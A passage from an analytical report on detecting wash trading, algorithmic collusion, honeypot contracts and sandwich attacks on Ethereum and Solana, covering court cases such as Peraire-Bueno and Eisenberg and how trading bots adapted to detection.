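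Other estimates for Polymarket vary widely. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, attributed about a third of the volume on the 2024 presidential market to wash trading. Chaos Labs first removed likely market makers, then compared users' buying, selling and holdings. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median wash-trading share of 0.97 per cent across 600 markets, with a maximum of 22.2 per cent. It counted only trades in which a wallet dealt with itself or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner, and it describes the result as a lower bound. A median across markets can also be low when most of the wash trading is in a few busy ones, so this finding doesn't contradict the 25 per cent estimate.

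Narrow rules give low figures elsewhere too. Sirolly and colleagues cite a study of 52 collections of NFTs (tokens that each represent a unique item), which estimated that at least 2.04 per cent of sales were suspicious. NFTs are easier to follow than most tokens because they usually can't be split. Sirolly and colleagues also cite research by Aloosh and Li on leaked records from Mt. Gox, where accounts trading with themselves made up 1.4 per cent of volume. The leaked records are as close to ground truth as this field gets, but that figure covers only the crudest form of wash trading.

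*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of meme coins, shows how much the ledger can add to price and volume data. The study first used prices and volumes to flag 3,264 suspected cases of wash trading, then checked the individual transactions and found strong evidence in 1,014 of them, or 31 per cent. The other 69 per cent may include wash trading that the second check missed, but price and volume data alone would have been a poor basis for accusing anyone.

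### Whether a public record helps colluders

Secret agreements are fragile because members can cheat. If a firm's sales fall, it may not know whether demand is weak or a partner has quietly cut its prices. Cong and He (2019), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, argue that a blockchain can remove this uncertainty. The computers that maintain the ledger need information about transactions to agree on them, and firms can use the same information to check on each other. This makes cheating easier to detect and collusion easier to sustain. As a remedy, they suggest keeping the firms that use a blockchain separate from those that maintain its records.

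Daian and colleagues' auction model supports the general idea, since cooperation there depends on seeing a rival's bid quickly. But there are several objections.

Blockchains also make it easier to enter a market, as Cong and He point out. Anyone can deploy a bot, so if a colluding group leaves profitable trades untouched, newcomers have a reason to take them. A cheating member can do the same from a new address. The others would see that somebody had broken the agreement but not who, so they could only punish everyone, including themselves.

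Timing also weakens the argument. With private order flow, members learn about a completed trade only after the block is published, and they may never learn about a losing bid. The information comes soon enough for a slow arrangement such as dividing up pools, but too late for taking turns within one auction.

Finally, regulators and customers can read the same ledger. Whether this deters colluders depends on how well outsiders can distinguish the four explanations, which is easier for the colluders because they know what they agreed. A public record probably helps an existing cartel police its members, but none of the bot studies above shows that it has created a cartel.

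### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Bots might also learn to coordinate without anyone planning it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulations and no data from real markets.

In the simulated market, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Others, called noise traders, buy and sell at random, and a market maker helps set the price. An informed trader who buys heavily pushes up the price for all the informed traders, so as a group they earn most by trading cautiously. But each still has an incentive to trade more while the others hold back.

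The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates from the results. The programs can't communicate, and their only information about the past is the previous period's price and asset value. They still learned, in two ways, to earn more than they would have under competition.

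When there was little noise and prices were not very efficient, the trading programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level they had learned, and aggressively after a large deviation. This is tacit coordination, because each program limits its trading based on how the others would react.

That strategy isn't available when there is more noise, because a cheater is hard to detect, or when prices are more efficient, because informed trading moves them too much. The programs still traded cautiously in these conditions, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trading has volatile results, and after one very bad result a program may abandon it and never learn that it pays well on average. After a lucky result, the program keeps trading aggressively until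 its estimate falls back to the true average or it gets a very bad result. Over time, the programs stop using aggressive strategies.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. He is right that neither mechanism involves an explicit agreement. His objection is strongest for the second, where each program would trade just as cautiously without any information about the others' restraint. By the definitions above, those are independent bots with the same fault. The price-trigger strategy is different because it includes a punishment, but both mechanisms leave other investors worse off.

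Less noise raises the excess profits from price triggers but lowers those from faulty learning. An outsider with good profit estimates could therefore try to tell the two mechanisms apart by comparing quiet and busy periods, although real markets change in many other ways at the same time.

All the simulated traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this uniformity helps both mechanisms but isn't strictly necessary, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. It shows that collusive profits are possible without communication, but not how often real trading bots earn them.

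### Auditing an algorithm from its data

One response is to test behaviour instead of looking for agreements. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), a theoretical paper, proposes such an audit for sellers' pricing algorithms. The test is based on regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same.

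For example, suppose a seller with no costs charges 10 dollars and sells four items a day, earning 40 dollars. At 8 dollars it would have sold seven and earned 56, so its regret is 16 dollars a day. Persistently high regret is a warning sign of collusion, because a competitive seller would soon cut the price, while a cartel member would keep it high to avoid retaliation from the others.

The audit uses calibrated regret, which makes this comparison separately for each price the seller has charged. A weaker version compares the seller's total earnings only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a rival can manipulate an algorithm into charging more than the competitive price even if the algorithm passes the weaker version.

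Nobody observes what would have sold at 8 dollars, so the original audit required an algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being used and to keep extra data. An auditor could then estimate the missing sales. Adding this to an existing algorithm reduces the seller's profit somewhat and takes time. The 2025 version drops the requirement to try every price. Instead, it calculates the highest regret consistent with the data and checks whether even that is low.

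Hartline and colleagues interpret this as a per se rule, so a regulator could act on the result without proving an agreement or intent. Both kinds of behaviour in Dou and colleagues' simulations would probably fail the test, since in each case a trader could have earned more in the short run by trading more aggressively. A badly written bot would probably fail too, and the test wouldn't distinguish it from the other two.

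For trading bots, the blockchain would supply part of the missing data. An auditor can use a pool's pricing formula to calculate what a bot would have earned from a trade it skipped, if no rival had taken it first. But the auditor would also need the losing bids, the bot's costs and the trades it knew about. Those records are on the operator's machines, so an outsider could not carry out the audit alone, though a regulator could demand one.

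## Detecting deception and intent

A regulator who uses Hartline and colleagues' audit can act on harmful prices without determining what the seller intended, but intent matters when someone accuses a bot's operator of deception. Deception means causing a false belief with a signal that is meant to mislead, so the accuser has to show a signal, a false belief, a causal link between them, and an intent to mislead.

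A false belief alone is not enough to show deception. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a data site that listed millions of dollars in imaginary sandwich profits. The site gave its readers a false belief, but nothing suggests that anybody planned it.

### Signals on a chain

A bot rarely makes statements, so an outsider first has to decide which of its actions count as signals.

| Signal | Who or what reads it | How it can mislead |
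|---|---|---|
| A token's name | Buyers, wallets, other bots | Anyone can give a new token the name of a well-known one; only the contract's address tells them apart |
| A contract's apparent behaviour | People who read the code, programs that test-run it | A payout that looks available may depend on a condition that no outsider can meet |
| A pending order | Anyone watching the mempool | The sender may intend to cancel it or stop it from running as expected |
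| A message to other software | The program that receives it | A field may contain a false value |

Trading volume can be a signal too, which is why wash trading works.

Courts have dealt with pending orders most often in spoofing cases, where a trader places a large order to move the price and plans to cancel it. In 2023 an American appeals court upheld the convictions of two precious-metals traders for this. Its opinion in *United States v. Edward Bases* explains that orders on the Chicago futures exchange "communicate buying and selling interest", and that larger orders affect the price more. An order can therefore mislead other traders even if the person who placed it says nothing. On Ethereum, an outsider would often need a saved copy of the mempool to find such an order.

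### Fooling a person or exploiting a program

Most of the readers in the table can be software. A simple trading bot compares some numbers and sends a transaction, so it probably doesn't believe anything.

An investigator can still test whether a false input misled a program by replacing the false value with the true one, running the program again, and comparing the results. If the program acts differently, the false value caused the original action; otherwise, it made no difference. This test works whether or not the program has beliefs.

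It is clearest to say that such an input misled the program, and to keep "deceived" for people. Misleading a program can also deceive its operator. An operator who writes a rule such as "trade whenever the simulation shows a profit" is relying on the simulation, even if they are asleep when somebody feeds it false prices. But an attacker can exploit a program without giving it false information, for instance by using a function that its author forgot to restrict. A log of completed transactions may look much the same in both cases, because in each the program ran and the money moved.

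### Contracts built as bait

Some of the clearest deception on Ethereum targets people who read code. A honeypot is a smart contract that seems to have a bug letting anyone who sends it ether withdraw more than they sent. In fact, the contract's creator keeps whatever they send.

One well-known design offers the contract's whole balance to anyone who sends at least as much as the contract holds. Suppose it holds 1 ETH and someone who reads the code sends 1 ETH, expecting to get 2 ETH back. Ethereum adds a payment to the balance before the contract's code runs, so the code compares the 1 ETH payment with a balance of 2 ETH. The payment is too small, as any other amount would be.

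In *The Art of The Scam*, Torres and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic study of honeypots and built HoneyBadger, a detector that analyzes compiled code in three steps.

1. It follows the possible paths through the contract while treating the inputs as unknowns, a technique called symbolic execution. This shows which paths no input can reach.
2. It checks that the contract can both receive money and pay it out. A contract that can't do both is no use as a honeypot.
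3. It applies a separate test for each of eight known tricks. For the design above, it looks for a payout of the balance plus the sender's payment on a path that can never run.

Torres and colleagues ran HoneyBadger on 151,935 unique contracts and confirmed at least 282 unique honeypots. Of the flagged contracts they could check by hand, 87 per cent were genuine honeypots, which implies about 40 false alarms. That is a good result given how rare honeypots are. Counting identical copies, they found 690 honeypots, which had caught 240 victims and earned their creators more than $90,000.

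A detector designed around eight known honeypot tricks will miss new ones. *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) therefore trained a model on how money moved between a contract, its creator and everyone else, along with features such as the length of the source code. To test the model on unfamiliar tricks, the researchers removed all examples of one trick from the training data, tested the model on those examples, and repeated this for each trick. The model could still detect the excluded tricks, and it also led the researchers to two that nobody had catalogued.

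Neither detector measures the creator's intent. An honest programmer could get the balance comparison wrong, and the contract would trap money in the same way. But an honest mistake is unlikely here because the creator also put money in the contract, chose to publish the source code, and kept a way to withdraw everything.

Another of the eight tricks is even harder to explain innocently. The creator inserts a long run of blank spaces before a crucial instruction, pushing it out of view on a popular website that displays source code. The spaces don't affect the program, so their only purpose can be to change what a person sees. They disappear when the code is compiled, so the best evidence of an intention to mislead is on the website, with no trace of it on the blockchain.

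### The bait that caught jaredfromsubway

On 20 June 2026, an attacker used the same idea against a program, jaredfromsubway.eth, the sandwich bot at the centre of the dispute over consent. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, an analysis by the blockchain security firm Blockaid, explains that the attacker created impostor tokens and rigged pools that made trading them look profitable. When the bot took the trades, it gave the attacker's contracts approvals, which are standing permissions to spend its tokens. The approvals stayed open, and the attacker later used them to take the bot's real money.

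According to CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, the underlying fault was that the bot didn't use up or cancel these permissions after each trade. The attacker exploited this weakness by using a false market to mislead the bot into dealing with the attacker's contracts. If either the deception or the open permissions had been missing, the attack would have done little or no damage.

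Blockaid and CertiK both put the loss at about $7.5 million, while Miller (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of JaredFromSubway*, gives "over $15 million" without a breakdown. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it fits the reported token amounts. CertiK values the loss at 4,424 ETH, which implies a price of about $1,695 per ETH. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that the attacker took 1,474.58 WETH along with USDC and USDT, then converted everything into about 4,427 ETH. At CertiK's price, the WETH was worth $2.5 million, which leaves about $5 million for the USDC and USDT. A loss of $15 million would need an ether price of about $3,400, twice the actual price. The higher figure may come from counting both the stolen tokens and the ether that the attacker bought with them, which together come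 to almost exactly $15 million.

The log supports a strong inference about intent. Somebody made tokens that imitated others, built pools for them, waited for permissions and used them to empty the bot. Each step cost money, and the steps make sense together only as a trap. It is much less clear that anyone was deceived. Martin points out in *JaredFromSubway's bot lost $7.5M to fake tokens. We had already flagged them* that no human signed anything. The bot's operator presumably believed that its checks would reject a fake market, but that was the operator's own mistake, made before the attacker did anything.

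Martin also writes that his firm's scanner had flagged the bait tokens as fakes up to a day before the theft. If so, an outsider could have recognised the false signal before it did any harm. But Martin is promoting the scanner, and its warnings are only useful if it doesn't also flag many harmless tokens.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

Two American prosecutions are a better test of how far actions can establish deception, because the defendants were known and there was little dispute about what they had done.

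In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in roughly 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the judge's account of their method. The brothers ran Ethereum validators and submitted eight bait transactions that looked like good sandwich targets. The bots placed trades around them, and the resulting block went to a relay. The relay is supposed to keep a block's contents secret until the validator has signed the header, a summary that commits the validator to that block.

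The brothers signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers then built a different block, in which the bots' purchases went ahead but the brothers' own trades replaced the bait. In one example from the trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, among other offences. In an amicus brief (a submission by an outside party), the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, notes that wire fraud traditionally requires a "material misrepresentation", a false statement or signal that could influence its recipient. Prosecutors argued that the brothers had misrepresented themselves by posing as honest validators.

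The defence called this allegation "nonsensical". According to Blockworks, it argued that a validator is just code, and that code anyone can read cannot pose as anything. This argument is too broad, since the honeypots show that people can use readable code to create a false impression. A better objection is that "honest" can simply describe software that follows the protocol. In a brief opposing the prosecution's theory, Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, traces the word to the "honest nodes" in Bitcoin's original white paper. In that technical sense, running an honest validator doesn't necessarily mean promising other traders to behave well.

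After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 16 November 2026 she acquitted both brothers. She concluded that the government "failed to prove that the Peraire-Buenos made any material misrepresentations" (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). According to Chowdhary, she also found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient".

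This is close to the test of rerunning a program with the true value. The relay would also have released the block if the fields had been correct, so the zeros did not mislead it. They helped the brothers by making the header invalid, which caused the rest of the network to reject the relay's copy of the block and left room for the brothers' version. The software that rejected the header had read it correctly, so the false values helped the attack without misleading any program.

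The eight bait transactions are a more plausible example of a misleading signal because they did change the behavior of the bots, which treated them as ordinary customers' orders, as the brothers intended. On a futures exchange, a court might compare them to a spoofer's orders. Clarke sees Ethereum differently, describing it as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", without the safeguards of a regulated market. A bait transaction doesn't misrepresent anything if nobody on Ethereum is entitled to assume that pending orders are sincere.

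That is a reasonable answer to the question of fraud, but the bait may still have been meant to mislead. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke some other law. An outsider who treated her ruling as the correct label for this case would be mistaking a legal finding about proof for a fact about the brothers' intent.

### The Eisenberg case

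Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on Solana, in October 2022. He held a large position there that gained value when the price of Mango's token, MNGO, rose. He bought MNGO heavily on other exchanges, its price rose steeply within minutes, and Mango's software let him borrow other customers' deposits against his paper gains. He did not intend to repay the loans. A jury convicted him on three counts in 2024.

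Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. He vacated the commodities fraud and market manipulation convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, a problem unrelated to deception. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show a false representation to Mango Markets, which ran on smart contracts that let customers borrow against the current value of their collateral.

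Prosecutors could have tried Eisenberg again on the first two counts. In November 2026, Toon still described the charges as overturned and attributed this to reasoning similar to Clarke's, but that reasoning applies only to the wire fraud count.

The case also shows that the same trades can count as a signal in one place but not in another. According to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court accepted that a platform's functions can define what its users expect from each other. But it judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market instead. The ledger could show the same loan and price rise under either standard.

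Defendants who argue that the code allowed what they did can still be convicted. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reports that another man, accused of taking $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, told a Manhattan judge he had done nothing malicious with its code. A jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering in October 2026 after about two hours, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

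### The argument from acts to intent

These cases suggest a general argument against detecting deception from a log.

1. A log fixes what an agent did.
2. Whether the agent deceived anyone depends also on what its signals meant to others, what they believed as a result, and what the operator intended.
3. The same acts are compatible with different meanings, beliefs and intentions.
4. So a log alone cannot settle whether there was deception.

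The first premise somewhat overstates what the log records. Some of the important acts in these cases took place outside it, such as the brothers' message to the relay and the blank spaces on a website. Adding those to the record would help but would not affect the rest of the argument.

The second premise follows from the definition. Someone could reject it by defining deception purely by behaviour, for example as any false input that changes what another program does. An outsider with a copy of the program could then often detect deception by rerunning it. But this definition would also cover accidents, such as a faulty price feed that causes bots to lose money.

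Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. When anyone can buy a token but only its creator can sell it, the restriction has no obvious honest use, and a buyer who knew about it would pay nothing. The purpose of such a restriction seems clear from the code alone. Intent is much harder to infer from a slightly different condition. The companies behind USDC and USDT can stop any address from moving its tokens, and they say so publicly. A swindler could write the same power into a new token and not tell buyers. The code of the two contracts might be identical, and only what buyers had been told would differ.

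The third premise therefore holds even for suspicious code, because a public warning could make almost any trap honest. But the conclusion is only that the log cannot *settle* the matter. It can still make deception very likely. How likely depends on how much more often a feature occurs in deceptive cases than in honest ones:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (share of deceptive cases with it ÷ share of honest cases with it)

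An outsider can infer a lot from a bait contract but very little from a single cancelled order, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose one new token in 100 is a trap, and that 90 per cent of traps and 0.1 per cent of honest tokens let only the creator sell. This feature is 900 times as common among traps, so finding it raises the odds of a trap from 1:99 to about 9:1, or a 90 per cent chance. Now suppose one order in 100 is a spoof, and that traders cancel 90 per cent of spoofs and 60 per cent of honest orders within seconds. Quick cancellation is only 1.5 times as common among spoofs, so it raises the chance that an order is a spoof from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

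Evidence from outside the chain can raise the odds of intent to deceive much further. The 2024 indictment of the Peraire-Bueno brothers describes a four-stage planning document whose first stage was called "The Bait". This document is much better evidence of the purpose of the eight transactions than the transactions themselves. The indictment also alleges that the brothers searched online for ways to hide their involvement, for lawyers who knew about cryptocurrency, and for the crimes that prosecutors later charged them with. These searches are weaker evidence, because people who believe they have done nothing illegal may also worry about being sued or arrested after taking $25 million.

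The brothers plainly intended to take the bots' money, just as Eisenberg intended to take Mango's deposits, but both judges found that the prosecution had failed to prove a misrepresentation. A private plan or search can't be the misrepresentation that a wire fraud charge requires, because the victims never saw it. A message from the operator to the victim would be more useful, because it could itself be the misrepresentation.

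## How bots and traders changed once they were watched

Researchers usually test a detection rule on past trades. The rule may stop working once somebody acts on the results, for example by punishing the people behind the flagged trades, because those people then have a reason to behave differently.

Bots that are being watched can stop attacking, move their attacks to a place where outsiders keep no records, or change the attacks so that the detection rule no longer matches them. The rule's count falls in every case, but traders are better off only if the attacks have stopped.

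### Solana's campaign against sandwich bots

Solana has no built-in public mempool, but for a while Jito's feed of pending transactions served as one. Traders used it for front-running even though Jito's terms of service banned this, according to CoinDesk's *Solana Client Developer Jito Ends 'Mempool' Function* (2024). Jito tried to filter out their sandwich attacks. The filters "became a cat-and-mouse game with MEV searchers", and on 8 March 2024 Jito announced it would shut the feed within hours.

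Sandwich attacks had just peaked at 125,169 a day when the mempool closed, and then dropped abruptly. They didn't disappear, because some validators set up private mempools. Helius' *Solana MEV Report* says the closure immediately reduced harmful MEV, while Gerzon, Weintraub and colleagues (2025) write that it did not reduce MEV activity. Whether attacks fell depends on the baseline, since Heimbach and colleagues count an average of 28,000 a day over the next three months, which is far below the peak but three times the average for the whole period before the closure.

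Validators were the next target. A Solana validator produces blocks in proportion to its stake, which is the SOL that its operator and others have assigned to it. Large stake pools decide which validators receive their customers' SOL. A validator that loses this stake earns less but can keep running.

In June 2024 the Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, dropped 32 operators from its delegation programme. A source cited by Cryptonewz (2024) said they accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the programme's stake. Marinade, which auctions stake to validators, followed in February 2025, and SolanaFloor's *Marinade DAO Proposes Blocklisting 73 Validators to Combat Sandwich Attacks on Solana* (2025) describes the vote. In October 2025 Jito removed another 15 validators from its own pool, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Jito cracks down on Solana validators after on-chain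 report exposes MEV abuse*.

Heimbach and colleagues split their Solana data at these four dates. The last column below is their daily average multiplied by the share of attacks made in three consecutive transactions.

| Period | Attacks per day | Three consecutive transactions | Spanning blocks | Consecutive attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to March 2024 | 9,000 | 54% | 39% | 4,900 |
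| March to June 2024 | 28,000 | 87% | 13% | 24,000 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | 46,000 | 84% | 15% | 39,000 |
| February to October 2025 | 26,000 | 18% | 79% | 4,700 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 20,000 | 1% | 96% | 200 |

Attacks fell by about 57 per cent between the third period and the last, but an outsider who counted only those made in three consecutive transactions would have seen a fall of more than 99 per cent.

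Something like this may have happened in practice. In spring 2025, Max Resnick of Anza, which develops Solana software, said that sandwich attacks were "way down". Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks ‘way down’* supports this with data from Ghost, a sandwich tracker, which put attackers' profits in March and April below those of a year earlier. But in the table, the two periods that contain those months have nearly the same number of attacks per day. Each attack may have earned less, and the year-earlier figures include the first week of March 2024, before the closure, when attacks were near their peak. Ghost's detector may also have been missing the new kind of attack. Jito later used Ghost's data to choose 28 validators for removal. According to the discussion under Jito's *JIP-22*, the first batch relied on the detector's original version, and the second added a new version with "a wider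 spectrum of sandwiching strategies".

The blockchain explorer Solscan has also adjusted, and now lists single-block and multi-block attacks separately. Solscan's *Understanding MEV and Sandwich Attacks on Solana* notes that multi-block attacks have to be pieced together from activity in different blocks. A rule that searches more blocks will also match more coincidences, so its other tests need to be stricter.

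### Disguise or lost access

Some of the move across blocks was probably an attempt to hide, but bots that had lost their access to validators would have produced the same pattern. A bot needs some control over the order of transactions to place one trade directly before a victim's and another directly after it. A bot that learns of the victim's trade other than through a validator has to send its own trades separately, and they may end up in different blocks.

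Private orders on Ethereum support this second explanation. Bots that attack them know little about where the victim's trade will land, and a median of 58 transactions separates the bot's first trade from the victim's, compared with a median of one in Ethereum's public mempool. Nobody was removing Ethereum validators for hosting sandwich attacks, so this uncertainty alone can spread an attack out. On Solana, 39 per cent of attacks already spanned blocks while Jito's feed was open, though that share fell to 13 per cent in the three months before the first removals.

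Deliberate disguise is easier to recognise when bots divide an attack among several accounts or split one leg into parts. On Solana, the share of such attacks rose sharply around the time Jito closed its feed. Attacks with a split leg became significant in mid-2025 and made up about 6 per cent of all attacks by mid-2026. Heimbach and colleagues think the attackers were avoiding detection, but acknowledge that selling slowly can also get a better price.

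As the link to particular validators weakened, victims became concentrated among users of a few trading applications. Users of one application, Axiom, made up 41.4 per cent of victims in the second quarter of 2025. In each quarter, Axiom's share of victims was between 13.6 and 20.9 times its share of all swaps. Counting only attacks with a single victim roughly halves that excess, but it remains large.

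To protect these users, Axiom had put a flag on 98.5 per cent of the attacked transactions. The flag stops Jito's system from putting another trade ahead of the flagged one in the same bundle (a group of transactions submitted together), but it has no effect outside Jito's bundles. Only 16.5 per cent of the sandwiches on flagged Axiom trades included the payment to Jito that a bundle normally carries, so most of the attacks seem to have happened outside those bundles.

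None of this proves that Axiom leaks orders. Its users may simply trade more obscure tokens, in small pools where a sandwich pays better.

### No control group

The removals may have caused the decline in attacks, but we can't observe what would have happened on Solana without them. Resnick attributes the decline to a change in how traders' software sends transactions, which means fewer validators see each one before it runs. The amount of trading also changed, and the daily attack counts don't adjust for it. Dividing attacks by the number of swaps in vulnerable pools would help correct for this.

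The decline also appears to have begun before Marinade's members finished voting. Heimbach and colleagues date its start to January 2025, and the vote was still under way in mid-February. Jito also intervened outside the four dates, blacklisting a group of validators in September 2024 and carrying out two more rounds before October 2025.

Between February and October 2025, 9 per cent of attacks took place in blocks produced by validators whose blocks clearly contained too many attacks. Stopping all of those attacks would have cut the daily count by 9 per cent, but the count fell by about 23 per cent after the last removal. This suggests that most of the drop had another cause, though the estimate is rough because an attack that spans several blocks has no single producer.

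There is better evidence that the early removals failed. After the Solana Foundation acted in June 2024, the average number of attacks rose from 28,000 to 46,000 a day. Blockworks' *Solana ecosystem reckons with sandwich attacks* quotes a participant in a developers' chat whose data suggested that the remaining private mempools had taken business from those that lost their funding. In June 2024, validators that ran private mempools held about 10 per cent of the stake in Jito's pool. Jito later proposed another blacklist in *JIP-15*, and a forum member calculated that the validators on it held 15 per cent of the pool. The two lists came from different investigations, so the rise from 10 to 15 per cent may not be real, but there is no sign of a reduction.

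Punished validators may also have come back under other names. Marinade's *Introduction of a New Penalty Mechanism for Sandwich Attackers*, a proposal on its forum, asserts that attackers changed their identity addresses and started new validators. The number of validators with at least one and a half times their expected share of attacks rose from 27 to 172 after June 2024, partly because the period was longer and more validators could reach the minimum of 5,000 blocks. Only eight validators had such a high share in the last period, so new identities can't explain most of the attacks that continue.

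A stronger test would compare validators that lost stake with similar ones that kept it, before and after each removal. Jito publishes its blacklist, so an outsider could try this.

### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Under JIP-22's published rule, Jito flags a validator if its sandwich rate exceeds both 25 per cent and twice the median for all validators over ten epochs, or about 20 days. One forum member objected that honest validators rarely stay above 10 or even 3 per cent for long. A dishonest validator that read the rule could therefore host far more sandwiches than an honest one without being flagged.

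Secrecy avoids this problem but makes mistakes harder to find. Marinade's *Blacklist Policy* describes its method as proprietary, and JIP-15 relied on two lists, one of which used methods that had to stay private. At first, anyone could edit the public list attached to that proposal, and someone wrongly added at least one address. One validator on the list asked to appeal. It admitted briefly connecting to a private mempool but said the provider had claimed to do only arbitrage. The group in charge had no mandate to hear appeals, although it did drop the least serious cases from the list. JIP-22 later added an appeals process in which a validator can argue that the data are wrong or that it wasn't complicit.

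Driving the attacks into private mempools had another drawback. Lightspeed's *Sandwich talk* reports that fewer validators carried out attacks afterwards, but the rest were staking their substantial profits, which gave them more blocks to produce. Blockworks' *Solana should reintroduce a public mempool, researcher says* covers a proposal to bring back an open feed so that more bots would compete for the money. An open feed would also restore outsiders' access to a record of pending orders, but there were more than 100,000 attacks a day when the last one ended.

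### Ethereum's traders leave the public mempool

On Ethereum, it was mostly traders who moved out of public view. The share of swaps that appeared in the public mempool before entering a block fell from about 60 per cent in mid-2023 to below 20 per cent by mid-2026.

Private routing protects a trader because a bot can't buy ahead of an order it can't see. Heimbach and colleagues count 1.79 million sandwiches in Ethereum's public mempool over three years, but only 30,607 by bots that specialise in private orders. The second figure leaves out private orders attacked by other bots, but that omission can't explain such a large gap.

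The same secrecy leaves outsiders with less evidence. A detection rule can still find a sandwich, because the finished trade appears in the block. But nobody outside the private channel can save a copy of the pending order, so there is no independent record of when the trader sent it, whether an earlier version existed, or which bots could have read it.

Mancino and Rezzoli studied whether sandwich attacks cause traders to switch to private routing. They followed 36,205 addresses after their first sandwich attack in the public mempool, and 13,473 of them, or 37.2 per cent, began using private routing within 60 days. The share was 39.5 per cent among those that kept trading, and it rose to 54 per cent for addresses attacked seven times. Mancino and Rezzoli interpret this as learning. They report that only about 7.5 per cent stopped trading after a first attack, although their totals for all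 36,205 addresses imply 5.8 per cent.

Some victims did switch to private routing, but the attacks probably didn't cause much of the switching. Private routing was spreading anyway, from 31.8 per cent of all Ethereum transactions in November 2024 to 50.1 per cent in February 2025, and the study has no comparison group of traders who hadn't been attacked. Victims who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't. Many victims also traded again the same day, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a sign that most hadn't noticed the attack.

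Busy traders would appear to switch even without any change in behaviour. Suppose each transaction has a 2 per cent chance of looking private, either because an app happened to send it that way or because the mempool archive missed it. Over 25 transactions, the chance that at least one looks private is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40 per cent.

If a single private transaction counts as switching, that alone could produce the headline result. Addresses that are attacked more often also tend to make more transactions, which gives them more chances to send one privately, and this could explain the apparent learning effect. Repeating the calculation for equally active addresses that were never attacked would show how much of the effect remains.

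### Tracing a leaked order

When a bot attacks a private order, somebody must have leaked or guessed it. One possible source of leaks is an order-flow auction, which shows private orders to searchers and lets them bid to trade immediately afterwards. The auction gives the customer part of the winning bid and rejects bids that would harm the customer. MEV-Share and MEVBlocker hide some details of each order, while Blink and Merkle, which merged in 2026, show the full order to searchers they have approved.

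Once an order is in a block, the chain doesn't show whether it went through an auction. Heimbach and colleagues therefore checked 39,461 victims against the records of the four services and found 62.7 per cent in at least one set.

The unmatched share depends heavily on which records survive. It was 61 per cent for victims up to February 2025 but 18 per cent from August 2025, when the Blink records begin. Without those records, the later figure would have been 56 per cent, because 8,259 victims appear only there. Many of the earlier victims may also have gone through Blink or a similar service, but blockchain data can't show whether they did. Some unmatched victims may have been bystanders, since more than half of them shared a sandwich with at least one other victim.

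A match shows that searchers could see at least part of an order in the auction, but not that the attacker learned of it there. The order may instead have leaked from a wallet or from a service that kept no records. A third of all victims appear in the records of more than one auction, and Heimbach and colleagues suggest that a searcher could combine the partial details from two of them. Even a high match rate may mean little without a comparison to similar orders that nobody attacked. Blink handled 62 per cent of the matched victims, which would be unremarkable if it also handled about the same share of those orders.

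Timing can sometimes show where a bot probably learned of an order. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 private orders that were exposed in blocks the network discarded and that bots later sandwiched. Until the start of 2025, nearly all of these orders also reappeared in the public mempool. Since then, some bots have attacked orders that were visible only in the discarded block. The median attack on those orders made $37 after fees, compared with one cent for orders that had reappeared publicly, where more bots were competing.

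An outsider could learn more by experiment. The co-founder of Triton One, a company that provides access to Solana, told Blockworks that it sends small orders with loose price limits and checks who attacks them. An outsider who sent such orders through one auction at a time would know the route of every order, and so could test each auction directly.

### Evidence that some attacks did stop

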